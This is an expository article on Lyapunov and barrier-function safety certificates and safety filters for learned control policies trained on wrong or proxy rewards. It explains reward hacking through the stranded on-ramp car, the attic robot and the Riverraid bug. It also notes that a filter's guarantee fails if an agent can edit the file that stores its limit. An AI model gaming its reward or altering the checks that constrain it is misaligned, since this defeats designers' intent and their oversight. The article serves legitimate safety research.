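# Control-theoretic safety certificates for learned policies with misspecified rewards

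## Certificates, learned policies and misspecified rewards

In control theory, a safety certificate is a function of a system's state that is used to prove where the system can go, based on how the function's value changes as the system moves. The best-known kind, the Lyapunov function, proves that a system settles at a chosen point, while a barrier function proves that it stays inside a permitted set. Control engineers began using Lyapunov functions in earnest during the Cold War, for aerospace guidance. More recently, researchers have begun to attach certificates to policies that a computer learns by trial and error.

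Learned policies are usually trained by reinforcement learning, which searches for a policy that scores highly on a numerical reward. The reward that designers write down is often only a rough approximation of what they want, so a policy can score very well and still behave badly. A certificate might limit the damage, because its proof about the system's motion does not depend on the reward. For the same reason, the proof cannot show whether the reward was right.

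### States, policies and closed loops

A *state* is a list of numbers that describes a system at one moment. For a pendulum, the angle and the speed of rotation are enough. An *action* (control engineers usually say "input") is whatever the controller gets to choose, such as the torque at the pendulum's joint. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and a *dynamics model* is a formula f that gives the next state from the present state x and the action u:

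next state = f(x, u)

If the policy π sets the control input, so that u = π(x), each state determines the next one, or the probabilities of the possible next states if chance plays a part. The model and policy together form the *closed-loop system*, and a proof of stability or safety is about that combination. Changing the policy changes the system's motion, so the old proof may no longer apply.

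Much of the theory treats time as continuous and describes a system by its rate of change instead of its next state. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), a survey of the field, uses this form and notes that the discrete-time version is similar. This section uses discrete steps because they are easier to follow and reinforcement learning already uses them.

Reinforcement learning grew out of the Markov decision process, which operations researchers developed in the 1950s to model sequential choice under uncertainty. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a). *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) defines the goal as a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. This objective does not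 require the system to stabilise or to avoid any states unless the reward happens to encourage that behaviour.

The same objective can also be written using the policy's *occupancy measure*, which is the distribution of states and actions that it visits over time, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the fact that a policy's return, suitably scaled, is the average reward under its occupancy measure. An error in the reward therefore matters only to the extent that the policy visits the states and actions where the reward is wrong. If the reward is too high for some states and actions, optimisation pushes the policy towards them.

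### An energy that only falls

A swinging pendulum with friction loses energy and never gets it back, so eventually it hangs still. You can know this without solving its equations of motion. In his 1892 thesis, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov turned this observation into a general method. He saw that any function of the state can replace physical energy, provided it behaves as energy does in the pendulum. The work attracted little notice for decades.

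For a target state x*, a Lyapunov function V has to meet these conditions over some region:

- V(x*) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 at every other state.
- V(next state) < V(x) at every state other than the target.

The last of these is the *decrease condition*, and it is usually the hard one. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, require a little more, namely that V fall by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step:

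V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x), with 0 < κ < 1

After n steps, V is then at most (1 − κ)ⁿ times its starting value, so the system converges to the target at least as fast as a known rate.

The smallest useful example has a single number x as its state. Write x' for the next state, and let the dynamics be x' = x + 0.1u. Choose the policy u = −x, which pushes against whatever displacement there is. Then

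x' = x − 0.1x = 0.9x

One candidate is V(x) = x². At the next step V is (0.9x)² = 0.81x², so it falls by 19% every step, and κ = 0.19. For example, starting from x = 10, the state goes to 9, 8.1, 7.29 and so on, and drops below 1 at the twenty-second step. The algebra proves that V falls at this rate from every starting point and for all time, which no amount of simulation could do.

The same algebra shows that whether V falls depends on the policy. With u = −kx the next state is (1 − 0.1k)x, so V falls only if k lies between 0 and 20. At k = 25 the controller pushes in the right direction but far too hard, so the state overshoots to −1.5x and V more than doubles. Even so, from any nonzero x, *some* action would make V fall. Control theorists call a V with this property a *control Lyapunov function*. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) aim to learn one together with a controller in *Learning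 and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. A control Lyapunov function shows that a stabilising policy exists, but not that the policy in use is stabilising.

To use Lyapunov's method, an engineer must first find V. For most of the method's history, engineers designed certificates by hand for one system at a time, which Dawson and colleagues say took a good deal of intuition and luck. Numerical methods later automated the search for systems with polynomial dynamics, but they scale badly to systems with many state variables. The current approach is to train a neural network to represent V, often at the same time as the policy.

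Kushwaha and Biron trace the first use of these ideas in reinforcement learning to a more cautious approach by Perkins and colleagues, who designed several controllers by Lyapunov methods and let the learner decide only when to switch between them. The safety guarantee covered any switching rule the learner might arrive at, so a bad reward could have produced a poor switching rule without invalidating the guarantee.

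### Where the proof applies

The set of starting states from which the closed-loop system converges to the target is its *region of attraction*. For x' = 0.9x that is the whole number line. Most systems are less forgiving. Suppose the dynamics contain a cubic term that pushes the state outwards:

x' = x + 0.1(u + x³)

With the same policy u = −x, the next state is (0.9 + 0.1x²)x. From x = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.925 and the state shrinks. From x = 1, the state stays at 1. From x = 2, the multiplier is 1.3, so the state moves to 2.6 and keeps growing by a larger factor at each step. The region of attraction is the interval between −1 and 1, and V = x² is a valid certificate only inside that interval.

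With two or more state variables, a region in which V falls everywhere need not be a region of attraction. As Dai and colleagues point out, a trajectory can leave the region while V is still falling and enter states that nobody checked. The solution is to use only the set of states at which V is below some level c, with c small enough that the whole set fits inside the checked region. Since V cannot rise there, a trajectory that starts in the set stays in it.

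A discrete-time system could still jump past the edge of the checked region in a single step, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli keep c below the smallest value that V takes in the surrounding band that one step can reach. The resulting set is a certified region of attraction, and it is conservative. The region estimated in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) also always lies inside the true one. A starting state outside the certified set may be fine, but it has no guarantee.

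Convergence is also different from safety, at least in the narrow sense control theorists use. *Stability* concerns where the system ends up, while *safety* requires that no trajectory from the permitted starting states ever enters a given set of forbidden states. If the states between 2 and 3 are forbidden in the earlier system x' = 0.9x, a trajectory that starts at 5 passes through 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 and 3.28, then enters the forbidden set at 2.95 on the fifth step, so the system is stable but unsafe. The policy u = 0 keeps the system at 5 forever, which is safe but never brings it closer to 0.

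A Lyapunov function does provide some safety for free. A system that starts at 5 under x' = 0.9x never moves further than 5 from the target, so forbidding everything beyond 6 costs nothing. Forbidden sets that lie in the way need a barrier function, or a safety filter built on one, which corrects only those actions that would break the barrier's condition. (Usage varies. Kushwaha and Biron count both stability and respect for constraints as safety.)

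### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The *true reward* measures what the designer wants, and the *proxy reward* is the measure used to train the policy. According to *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), the usual reason they differ is that real tasks involve many aims, often conflicting ones, and designers fall back on something easier to measure or optimise. For example, the operator of a recommender system may care about its users' well-being, but the logs record clicks and watch-time.

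Pan and colleagues sort the resulting errors into three types by how they arise, illustrated here with traffic examples. Misweighting occurs when a designer who wants short commutes and low emissions gives emissions too little weight. An ontological error occurs when a designer uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. An error of scope occurs when a city measures the right quantity in too few places, such as only on highways, which can push congestion into side streets.

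A standard illustration of the second kind is a simulated road network in which cars join a highway from an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow a model of human driving, and a learned policy controls the rest. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy is average speed. Each merging car slows the highway traffic a little, and highway cars greatly outnumber cars on the ramp, so training sometimes produced a policy that stopped its cars on the ramp and left them there.

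A made-up example shows how keeping a car on the ramp can raise the proxy, average speed. Suppose there are nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 25 metres per second, and the average is 25. If it stays on the ramp, nine cars travel at 30 and one at 0, so the average is 27, even though the tenth driver never reaches their destination.

Failures like this are instances of Goodhart's law, the observation from the 1970s that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. AI researchers call them *reward hacking*. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot should clean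 an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable, but it earns its proxy reward only for the attic. The proxy therefore ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the true reward ranks them the other way round.

That definition covers whether things could go wrong but not how badly. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a reference policy, which they call the base policy. A proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The correlation requirement rules out absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. The base policy sets a threshold, so a merely mediocre result does not count as hacking.

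In the highway example, the base policy is a model of human driving. Among human drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so the proxy looked sensible. Its flaw was not visible in ordinary traffic because humans hardly ever park on an on-ramp indefinitely. This second definition is more practical for questions about certificates because there is often an existing controller to compare against.

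A *degenerate outcome* is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective or constraint while defeating its purpose. Pan and colleagues found one in the Atari game Riverraid when they rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that held the plane motionless at the start of the level while the simulation ran on. Constraints can also lead to degenerate outcomes. A robot that must never touch anyone can comply by never moving, and a vehicle that must not enter a zone can drive up to its edge and stay there.

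### Three claims that sound alike

Control theory has difficulty treating inaction as a failure, because stability proofs usually show that a system comes to rest. A car stopped on a ramp is not unstable in any usual engineering sense. Whether a "Lyapunov-based" method offers any protection against this failure depends on which of three claims its designers are making.

**A training term discourages violations.** The designer samples some states, measures how far each one breaks the decrease condition, and adds the total to the quantity that training minimises. At a single state the violation is

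max( V(next state) − (1 − κ)V(x), 0 )

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) trains a controller on a loss of this general kind, called Lyapunov risk. *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* (2021) notes that a true Lyapunov function brings the risk to zero for any choice of sampled states. However, zero risk on the sampled states does not imply a true Lyapunov function. In the system with the cubic term, if κ = 0.14 and all sampled states lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the penalty is exactly zero, but the system still diverges when started at x = 2.

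More samples help, but they still do not prove that the certificate's conditions hold at every state. Dai and colleagues warn that training can overfit to the sampled states and leave large violations elsewhere. Combining the penalty with a reward in a single objective adds another weakness, because optimisation can favour a violation whose reward outweighs the penalty.

To show that a condition holds throughout a region of a model, a program called a *verifier* searches the whole region for violations. *Neural Lyapunov Control* alternates between training and a solver that looks for counterexamples, which are added to the training set until the solver finds none. Dai and colleagues compute the largest violation anywhere in the region, which gives either a proof or the worst counterexample. A proof supports a far stronger claim than a low penalty does, because it covers every state in the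 region, including those that no one sampled.

The certificate is still a claim about f, which is someone's model of the machine. If an engineer overlooks the cubic term and models the system as x' = x + 0.1u, the proof that V falls by 19% a step from every starting point is valid for that model, but the real system diverges when started at 2. Dai and colleagues used a neural network fitted to simulated data as their model, so their theorem is about that network.

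V falls by less and less near the target, which makes a strict decrease hard to check numerically, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood of the target from the verification. They acknowledge that the check can then support a practical form of stability but does not establish convergence to the exact point.

**The system does what the designer wanted.** Systems engineers have long separated this from the previous claim. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) distinguishes verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two questions and defines validation as ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society. Proving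 a decrease condition verifies the system only against one particular specification.

The on-ramp example shows that a policy can be certified and still do badly on the true reward. Suppose the stranded car stopped by losing a tenth of its speed at each step. Its speed x then obeys x' = 0.9x, the same system as in the worked example, with standing still as the target. The square of the speed is a valid Lyapunov function, and any verifier would accept it because the conditions it checks don't include the true reward.

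Connecting a certificate to the designer's intent requires an extra premise. The simplest would be that the true reward is at least some number r whenever the system is inside the certified set. A policy's scaled return is an average of the reward over the states and actions it visits, so a policy that never leaves the set would then have a scaled return of at least r. But r is hard to know because it depends on the true reward, and designers use a proxy because they could not write the true reward down.

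## What a certificate proves whatever the reward, if the dynamics are known

A designer who cannot write down the true reward may still know how a machine moves and which states it must avoid. This is enough to prove some statements about its motion that hold for every reward, including a badly wrong one. The proofs are short, so they appear in full.

### Why the state stays inside and converges

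Take a closed-loop system whose next state is f(x, π(x)), and let Ω be the set of all states with V(x) ≤ c. Suppose that V is continuous, that Ω is bounded, and that at every state in Ω

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), with 0 < κ < 1

1. Start anywhere in Ω, so that V is at most c. After one step V is at most (1 − κ)c, which is less than c. Every state with V ≤ c belongs to Ω, so the next state belongs to it too.
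2. The condition therefore applies again at the next state, and at the one after that. The state never leaves Ω, a property that control theorists call *forward invariance*, and after n steps V is at most (1 − κ)ⁿc.
3. Draw a ball around the target, as small as you like. On the part of Ω outside the ball, V has some smallest value m, and m is positive because V is zero only at the target. Once (1 − κ)ⁿc has dropped below m, the state must be inside the ball, and it stays there because the bound keeps falling. So the state converges to the target.

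If we know only that V falls at each step, we have to rule out that it levels off at some value a above zero. When the closed-loop dynamics are continuous, the drop in V has a positive minimum d over the states of Ω with V ≥ a. If V levelled off at a, it would lose at least d at every step and eventually fall below a, which is a contradiction. So the state still converges, but at an unknown rate.

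A decay rate for V also doesn't directly give a decay rate for the distance to the target. In continuous time, Dawson and colleagues get one by requiring V to lie between two constant multiples of a power of the distance. In discrete time, if V lies between k₁ and k₂ times the squared distance, then after n steps the distance is at most √(k₂/k₁) · (1 − κ)^(n/2) times its initial value.

The proof uses only f, π, V and c, not the reward or the training method. A policy trained on a very poor proxy reward therefore gets the same guarantee as a hand-written one, provided both satisfy the inequality throughout Ω. If the system starts in Ω, the occupancy measure of such a policy lies entirely within Ω, so errors in the reward for states outside Ω do no harm.

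Training on a terrible proxy may well produce a policy that violates the inequality, so a guarantee that holds whatever the reward requires restricting the policy's actions. In each state, the designer can allow only the actions that make V fall fast enough. Any policy limited to these actions satisfies the inequality, so the proof covers it. This is why the controller-switching scheme in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) works with virtually any reinforcement learning algorithm.

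### Barrier functions

A Lyapunov function is stricter than necessary for safety alone. It makes Ω invariant, but it also makes every smaller set V ≤ c′ invariant, so V can never increase, even when nothing dangerous is near. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason for a weaker certificate that keeps the system inside one set but lets it move freely within it.

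A *control barrier function* h is zero or positive on the permitted set and negative outside it. (Some authors flip the sign.) In continuous time, every permitted state must have at least one available action for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, and a common choice is α(h) = ah for a constant a > 0. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the boundary, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as h approaches zero, so h cannot fall at all on the boundary. With α(h) = ah, a system that obeys the condition has h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−at), so h never becomes negative.

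In the 1940s Nagumo proved that if h is smooth and its slope does not vanish on the boundary of a set of this kind, the set is invariant exactly when h does not decrease anywhere on that boundary. Later "barrier certificates" extended this condition to the interior, which is stricter than necessary. The version with α comes from *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016).

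In discrete time it isn't enough to look at the boundary, because a state can jump over it. The condition has to bound the next value of h directly. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the standard form:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

If h starts at or above zero and the condition holds at every step, then after n steps h is at least (1 − γ)ⁿ times its starting value, and so still at or above zero. The Lyapunov argument has the same form, but with an upper bound on V that shrinks by a constant factor at each step instead of a lower bound on h. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert the continuous barrier condition exactly into the discrete one for a given time step Δt. For α(h) = ah, the conversion gives γ = 1 − e^(−aΔt).

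Wang and colleagues also distinguish two easily confused kinds of invariance. A set is *control invariant* if from each of its states some action keeps the system inside. It is *forward invariant* under a particular policy if that policy keeps the system inside. A control barrier function proves control invariance, which is a property of the machine and its actuators, so a controller must still choose the right actions.

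### The safety filter

A safety filter sits between the policy and the actuators. The policy outputs an action u₀ = π(x), and the filter applies the action nearest to u₀ that satisfies the barrier condition.

For many machines the input enters the equations of motion linearly, even if the state does not. The rate of change of h then has the form

dh/dt = p(x) + q(x)·u

where p(x) is the rate at which h would change with no input, and the vector q(x) measures how strongly each part of the input moves h. The filter has to solve

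minimise |u − u₀|² subject to p(x) + q(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x))

The quantity to minimise is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear, so this is a *quadratic program*, which a computer can solve fast enough to repeat at every control cycle. With no limits on the size of u, the answer even fits on one line. Let s be the shortfall, the amount by which the proposed action misses the condition:

s = −α(h) − p − q·u₀

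If s is zero or negative, the proposal is fine and the filter leaves it alone. If s is positive, the filter must add a correction that raises q·u by s. Any part of the correction at right angles to q leaves q·u unchanged and only makes the correction longer, so the shortest one points along q:

u = u₀ + (s / |q|²) q

If q is zero, no action has an immediate effect on h. The definition of a control barrier function then ensures that s is not positive, so there is nothing to correct.

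The policy appears in the filter's objective but not in its constraint, so the applied action satisfies the condition whatever the policy proposes. That is all the invariance proof relies on. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, a 2021 paper on such filters, describes the quadratic program as a filter for any reference control signal. In discrete time, the state stays in the set even if the policy is random, has memory, changes midway through the run, or is replaced by an adversary who chooses every proposal. In continuous time, the filtered action must also vary smoothly enough with the state for the equations of motion to have a solution.

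This is much stronger than constrained reinforcement learning, which puts limits into the training problem and relies on training to find a policy that respects them. It also explains why engineers are drawn to filters when they cannot analyse the decision-maker. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys designs in which a language model adjusts goals and settings every few seconds or minutes, a fast certified controller runs the machine, and every output of the language model passes through a runtime filter. Du and Chan add that formal stability proofs for the whole arrangement are mostly missing.

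In discrete time the program can be harder to solve. The constraint becomes h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), which may be nonlinear or even nonconvex in u, depending on f and h. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, found that the quadratic program generally becomes a nonlinear one. The guarantee is unchanged, but the filter may not find the nearest safe action in time.

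Some filters skip the optimisation. They apply the learned policy's action if the next state would stay in the safe set, and otherwise switch to a fallback policy that keeps the system inside it. This interferes as rarely as possible, but Wang and colleagues warn that the motion can become jerky when the learned policy keeps driving the system back to the boundary.

### A wrong reward behind a filter

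Return to the system x′ = x + 0.1u, and add the limit x ≤ 1. Take h = 1 − x, the remaining margin, and γ = 0.2. The next margin is

h′ = 1 − x − 0.1u = h − 0.1u

The condition h′ ≥ 0.8h becomes 0.1u ≤ 0.2h, or

u ≤ 2h

Everything is linear here, so the filter is still a quadratic program, and its solution is the smaller of the proposed action and 2h.

Suppose the designer wants x to stay near 0, but has by mistake set the reward equal to x. Training produces a policy that proposes u = 10 in every state. Without a filter, the system goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and on upwards. With the filter it moves like this:

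| Step | State x | Margin h | Largest action allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.512 | 1.024 |
| 10 | 0.893 | 0.107 | 0.215 |
| 20 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.023 |

The margin after n steps is 0.8ⁿ. It never reaches zero, so the system never crosses the limit. But the system gets as close as the filter permits, and is within 1% of the limit by step 21. Lowering γ makes the filter more conservative but only delays this. At γ = 0.05, the same policy takes 90 steps to get equally close.

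If the true reward is −x², the unfiltered policy does worse at every step, without end, while the filtered policy never gets less than −1 in any step. The filter therefore bounds the damage without anyone needing to know that the specified reward is wrong. But the filtered policy still gets nearly the worst result possible with x between 0 and 1, because it spends almost all its time next to the limit.

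A Lyapunov filter does better on this system. Suppose it requires x² to fall by at least 19% per step, which means |x′| ≤ 0.9|x|. At x = 0.5, the permitted actions run from −9.5 to −0.5. The same policy still proposes 10, the filter applies −0.5 instead, and the state goes to 0.45, then 0.405, and continues toward 0. The wrong reward's only effect is to make the system converge as slowly as the filter allows.

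But to build this filter, the designer had to know that 0 was the right state. If the right state had been 0.7, the filter would have driven the system to 0 just as reliably, overruling even a policy trained on the true reward. To build the barrier filter, the designer only had to know that x > 1 is bad. So how well a filter protects against a wrong reward depends on how much of the goal the designer can specify without using the reward. The designer may be able to specify all of it for a pendulum but very little for the recommender system of the previous section, whose operator cares about users' well-being.

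### What the guarantee takes for granted

All of this rests on assumptions, and a failure of any one of them can let the system leave the set.

The designer must know the dynamics. The filter computes the next margin from f, so if the real actuator is stronger than the modeled one, an action that looks safe may not be. The filter can tolerate some small errors. If a gust pushes the example's state to 1.1, the margin is −0.1, the filter requires u ≤ −0.2, and the state starts to move back. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a slightly enlarged version of the set stays invariant despite disturbances.

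The filter also needs an accurate measurement of the state. Suppose the sensor in the example reads 0.1 too low. At a true state of 0.95 it shows 0.85, the filter allows u = 0.3, and the state moves to 0.98. The sensor now shows 0.88, the filter allows 0.24, and the state moves to 1.004, which is over the limit even though the filter's calculations were correct. A designer who knows the size of the error can set the limit at 0.9, though this shrinks the range of states the system can use.

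A safe action must always exist within the actuators' limits. In the example, u = 0 is always safe because the system does not drift. If a constant disturbance pushed the state towards the limit by 0.05 per step, holding it at the boundary would require u = −0.5. If the motor could only reach −0.3, the state would rise by at least 0.02 per step whatever the filter did, and would eventually cross the limit from any starting state.

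Momentum causes a milder version of the problem. Wang and colleagues use a model car on a small race track, with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second and a maximum braking deceleration of 1 metre per second squared. Stopping from top speed would take 1.125 metres, so a car half a metre from a wall may still be on the track but unable to avoid a crash. The distance to the wall is therefore not a valid barrier function for this car, and the protected set has to include fewer positions at higher speeds.

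Ames, Coogan and colleagues describe a way to construct such a set. They pick a backup manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and define h(x) as the smallest margin that would occur if the manoeuvre began at x. For a car braking straight towards a wall, h(x) is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. Under mild conditions, h is a valid barrier function, and the manoeuvre is always one of the permitted actions. The set may be smaller than it needs to be, because a car that can't brake in time might still be able to swerve.

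The designer must also have specified the permitted set correctly, and the system must start inside it. The limit x ≤ 1, for example, permits x = −1,000. If the mistaken reward had been −x instead of x, the policy would have kept decreasing x and the filter would never have corrected an action. Designers can leave things out of a permitted set just as they can with a reward, but the set is easier to specify because it only has to separate acceptable states from unacceptable ones, not rank everything the system might do.

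The proof holds only if every action goes through the filter. It fails if a second controller adds its own input afterwards, or if an operator switches the filter off. It also fails if the policy can change the filter, as a software agent could if it had permission to edit the file that stores the limit.

Finally, the discrete-time condition covers only the moments when the controller acts. *Zero-order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) points out that it gives no guarantee for the motion in between. A fast vehicle could cut the corner of a forbidden zone between two samples even if it is outside the zone at both, so a designer has to add a margin for the distance the vehicle can travel in one step.

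Even when every assumption holds, the certificate proves only that the system stays in the set. The system may do nothing useful there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) documents that a filter can create resting points that the original controller did not have.

### When the policy is retrained

Retraining changes the closed-loop system, so the old convergence proof may no longer apply. For a simple system, we can calculate how much change the old certificate tolerates. With x′ = x + 0.1u, the policy u = −x and V = x², suppose retraining adds δ(x) to the action. The next state is 0.9x + 0.1δ(x), and V still falls whenever |δ(x)| < |x|. This condition allows the new policy to differ from the old one by almost 10 at x = 10, by almost 0.01 at x = 0.01, and not at all at the target.

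Retraining will rarely be that precise. If it adds a constant 0.5 to the policy's output, the next state is 0.9x + 0.05, and the system settles at 0.5 instead of 0. The old V still proves that a state between −1 and 1 stays there, since |0.9x + 0.05| is at most 0.95, but it no longer proves convergence to the target. If the policy is a neural network instead of u = −x, nobody can tell from the formula what retraining changed, so someone has to run the verifier again.

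Training the certificate separately does not avoid this. In *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020) train the policy and its certificates together because a barrier function learned without reference to the policy may be invalid once the policy is included. The resulting certificates are specific to that policy, so they must be checked again when the reward changes.

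Engineers can retrain the policy behind a filter without redoing the safety proof, because the filter's certificate concerns the available actions and not the policy. They can often build a filter from an old certificate for a single policy, since that policy always provides a safe action. Ames, Coogan and colleagues prove that if some policy keeps a closed and bounded set invariant, and the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary, then h is a control barrier function on that set.

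In discrete time, the construction keeps the old certified policy as a fallback. When the new policy outputs an action u, the construction computes V(f(x, u)) and applies u if the result is at most (1 − κ)V(x). Otherwise, it applies the old policy's action. The decrease condition then holds at every step, so the system keeps both invariance and convergence, however the new policy was trained. A looser test, V(f(x, u)) ≤ c, allows more of the new policy's actions but preserves only invariance.

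The filter needs the model and the state measurement while the machine runs, whereas a certificate for one fixed policy needs the model only during verification. The filter also has to stay in place, because training with it does not specifically push the policy to become safe by itself. The policy in the limit example still outputs u = 10 at every step, and if someone removes the filter when the system is at 0, the system crosses the limit on the second step.

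## Proofs that a certified system can still settle in the wrong place

A convergence proof covers only the specified target, just as a filter's safety proof covers only the permitted set. Simple counterexamples show how a system can satisfy every condition of a valid certificate and still end up somewhere the designer didn't want.

### A target written down wrongly

Suppose the designer of the earlier system, x′ = x + 0.1u with the policy u = −x, wanted the state to settle at 1 but wrote 0 in the specification. V = x² still falls by 19% at every step from every starting point, so a verifier accepts V as a certificate, and the state converges to 0. Even if the state starts at 1, it moves towards 0, and the true reward per step, −(x − 1)², falls from 0 towards −1.

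A short test run could easily miss that the system is settling in the wrong place. From x = 5, each of the first fifteen steps brings the state closer to 1 as well as to 0. The state is at 1.03 after the fifteenth step and starts to move away from 1 on the sixteenth, when it reaches 0.93. A controller with a stronger certificate just reaches the wrong point sooner. With u = −5x, for example, V falls by 75% per step instead of 19%.

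Checking the function (x − 1)² would expose the mistake, because it rises from 0 to 0.01 in one step from x = 1. But choosing that function requires knowing that the target is 1.

### Certificates built from a cost

Designers don't always choose V by hand. Optimal control and reinforcement learning both produce a natural candidate, the *value function*, which gives the total future cost of following a policy from each state. Let c(x) be the cost of one step, zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The total cost from x is the cost of the present step plus the total from the next state. This is the Bellman equation:

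V(x) = c(x) + V(x′)

Rearranging gives

V(x′) − V(x) = −c(x)

V is the total cost from x onward, so it falls at every step by exactly the cost of that step. If V is finite, it meets all three conditions for a Lyapunov function. For x′ = 0.9x and c = x², V = x²(1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = x²/0.19, or about 5.3x².

The derivation works for any such cost, including a wrong one, in which case the certificate proves progress on the wrong cost. For example, a designer with a proxy reward R can define the cost as the highest possible proxy reward minus R. If the total cost is finite, V proves that the system approaches the states where the proxy reward is highest, even if those states are bad and approaching them is reward hacking.

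The same policy may have no certificate under the true cost. In the wrong-target example, the true cost is (x − 1)², and the policy eventually incurs a cost of almost 1 at every step, so its total cost is infinite.

Discounting later costs by γ per step changes this result. The Bellman equation becomes V(x) = c(x) + γV(x′), and so

V(x′) − V(x) = (1 − γ)V(x′) − c(x)

The first term on the right is never negative, so V can now rise. V falls exactly when c(x) > (1 − γ)V(x), which means the present cost must exceed a weighted average of the present and all later costs. A policy that must cross a high-cost region to reach the target can fail this test along the way, even though it gets there.

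Discounting can also make it optimal never to reach the target. Suppose a robot can wait, with a penalty of 1 per step, or go to the target, with a single penalty of 15 and none afterwards. Without discounting, the total penalty for waiting forever is infinite, so the best policy is to go. With γ = 0.9, the total is only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the best policy is to wait. The robot will go only if γ is above 14/15.

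Here the cost function is right, and the discount alone causes the inaction. A verifier would detect the problem because the value stays at 10 while the robot waits (0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0), so the decrease condition fails. Some researchers add a learned correction to a discounted value function to restore the decrease. The undiscounted certificate for a wrong cost, however, passes every check.

### Stuck behind an obstacle

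Suppose the target and the forbidden states are both correct. A controller that combines a Lyapunov condition with a barrier condition can still fail to reach the target. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, proved this for a widely used design, which solves the following quadratic program at each moment:

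minimise |u|² + pw² subject to

- dV/dt ≤ −ρ(V) + w
- dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here ρ plays the same role for V as α does for h, and w is a slack variable that relaxes the Lyapunov condition, with a penalty weighted by p. The slack is necessary because an obstacle may stand between the system and its target, and then there may be no input that fully satisfies both conditions. The barrier condition has no slack, so safety takes priority.

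Picture a robot on a flat floor whose input is its velocity. The target is the origin, and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 stands due north of it, centred at (0, 3). The Lyapunov function in the simulations is

V = 3x₁² + 0.5x₂²

where x₁ is the distance east and x₂ the distance north. It penalises east–west displacement six times as heavily as north–south displacement, so its contours are ellipses stretched north to south. The barrier function h is half the squared distance from the obstacle's centre, minus a constant that makes it zero at the edge.

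When the robot is at the northernmost point of the obstacle, (0, 4.5), V falls fastest due south, straight into the obstacle. Sliding east or west along the edge raises V at first, because the sideways displacement adds more to V than the progress south removes. V rises from 10.1 at the top to 12.2 at the points (±1.37, 3.6), then falls to 1.1 at the southernmost point. To get around the obstacle, the robot would have to let V rise by about 20%. The controller moves it along the edge only in the direction that lowers V, so it stays at the top.

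Trajectories that start near the resting point return to it, so a small disturbance doesn't free the robot. In simulation, even a robot that started at (4, 4), well clear of the obstacle, never reached the origin. This happens even though V is a valid control Lyapunov function, h is a valid control barrier function, the system is linear, and there is only one convex obstacle. The robot stalls because the slack w equals ρ(V) at the resting point, which cancels the entire required decrease in V. An engineer could detect the stall by monitoring w, but the safety proof would remain valid.

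For this system, Reis and colleagues show that the robot can rest on the edge only where the gradients of V and h are parallel, with ∇V = c∇h for some c ≥ 0. Such a point is stable if V curves more strongly along the edge than c times h does. At the top of the obstacle, c is 3 and the curvatures of V and h along the edge are 6 and 1. The point is stable because 6 is greater than 3 × 1. If V weighted both directions equally, with V = 0.5x₁² + 0.5x₂², its curvature would be 1, which is less than 3. The robot could still balance at the top, but the slightest displacement would send it round the side and on to the target.

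(The published condition compares curvatures in every direction, and the top of this obstacle fails it in the north–south direction. The proof only uses directions along the edge, and Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, state the test in that form.)

### Repairs, and what they leave behind

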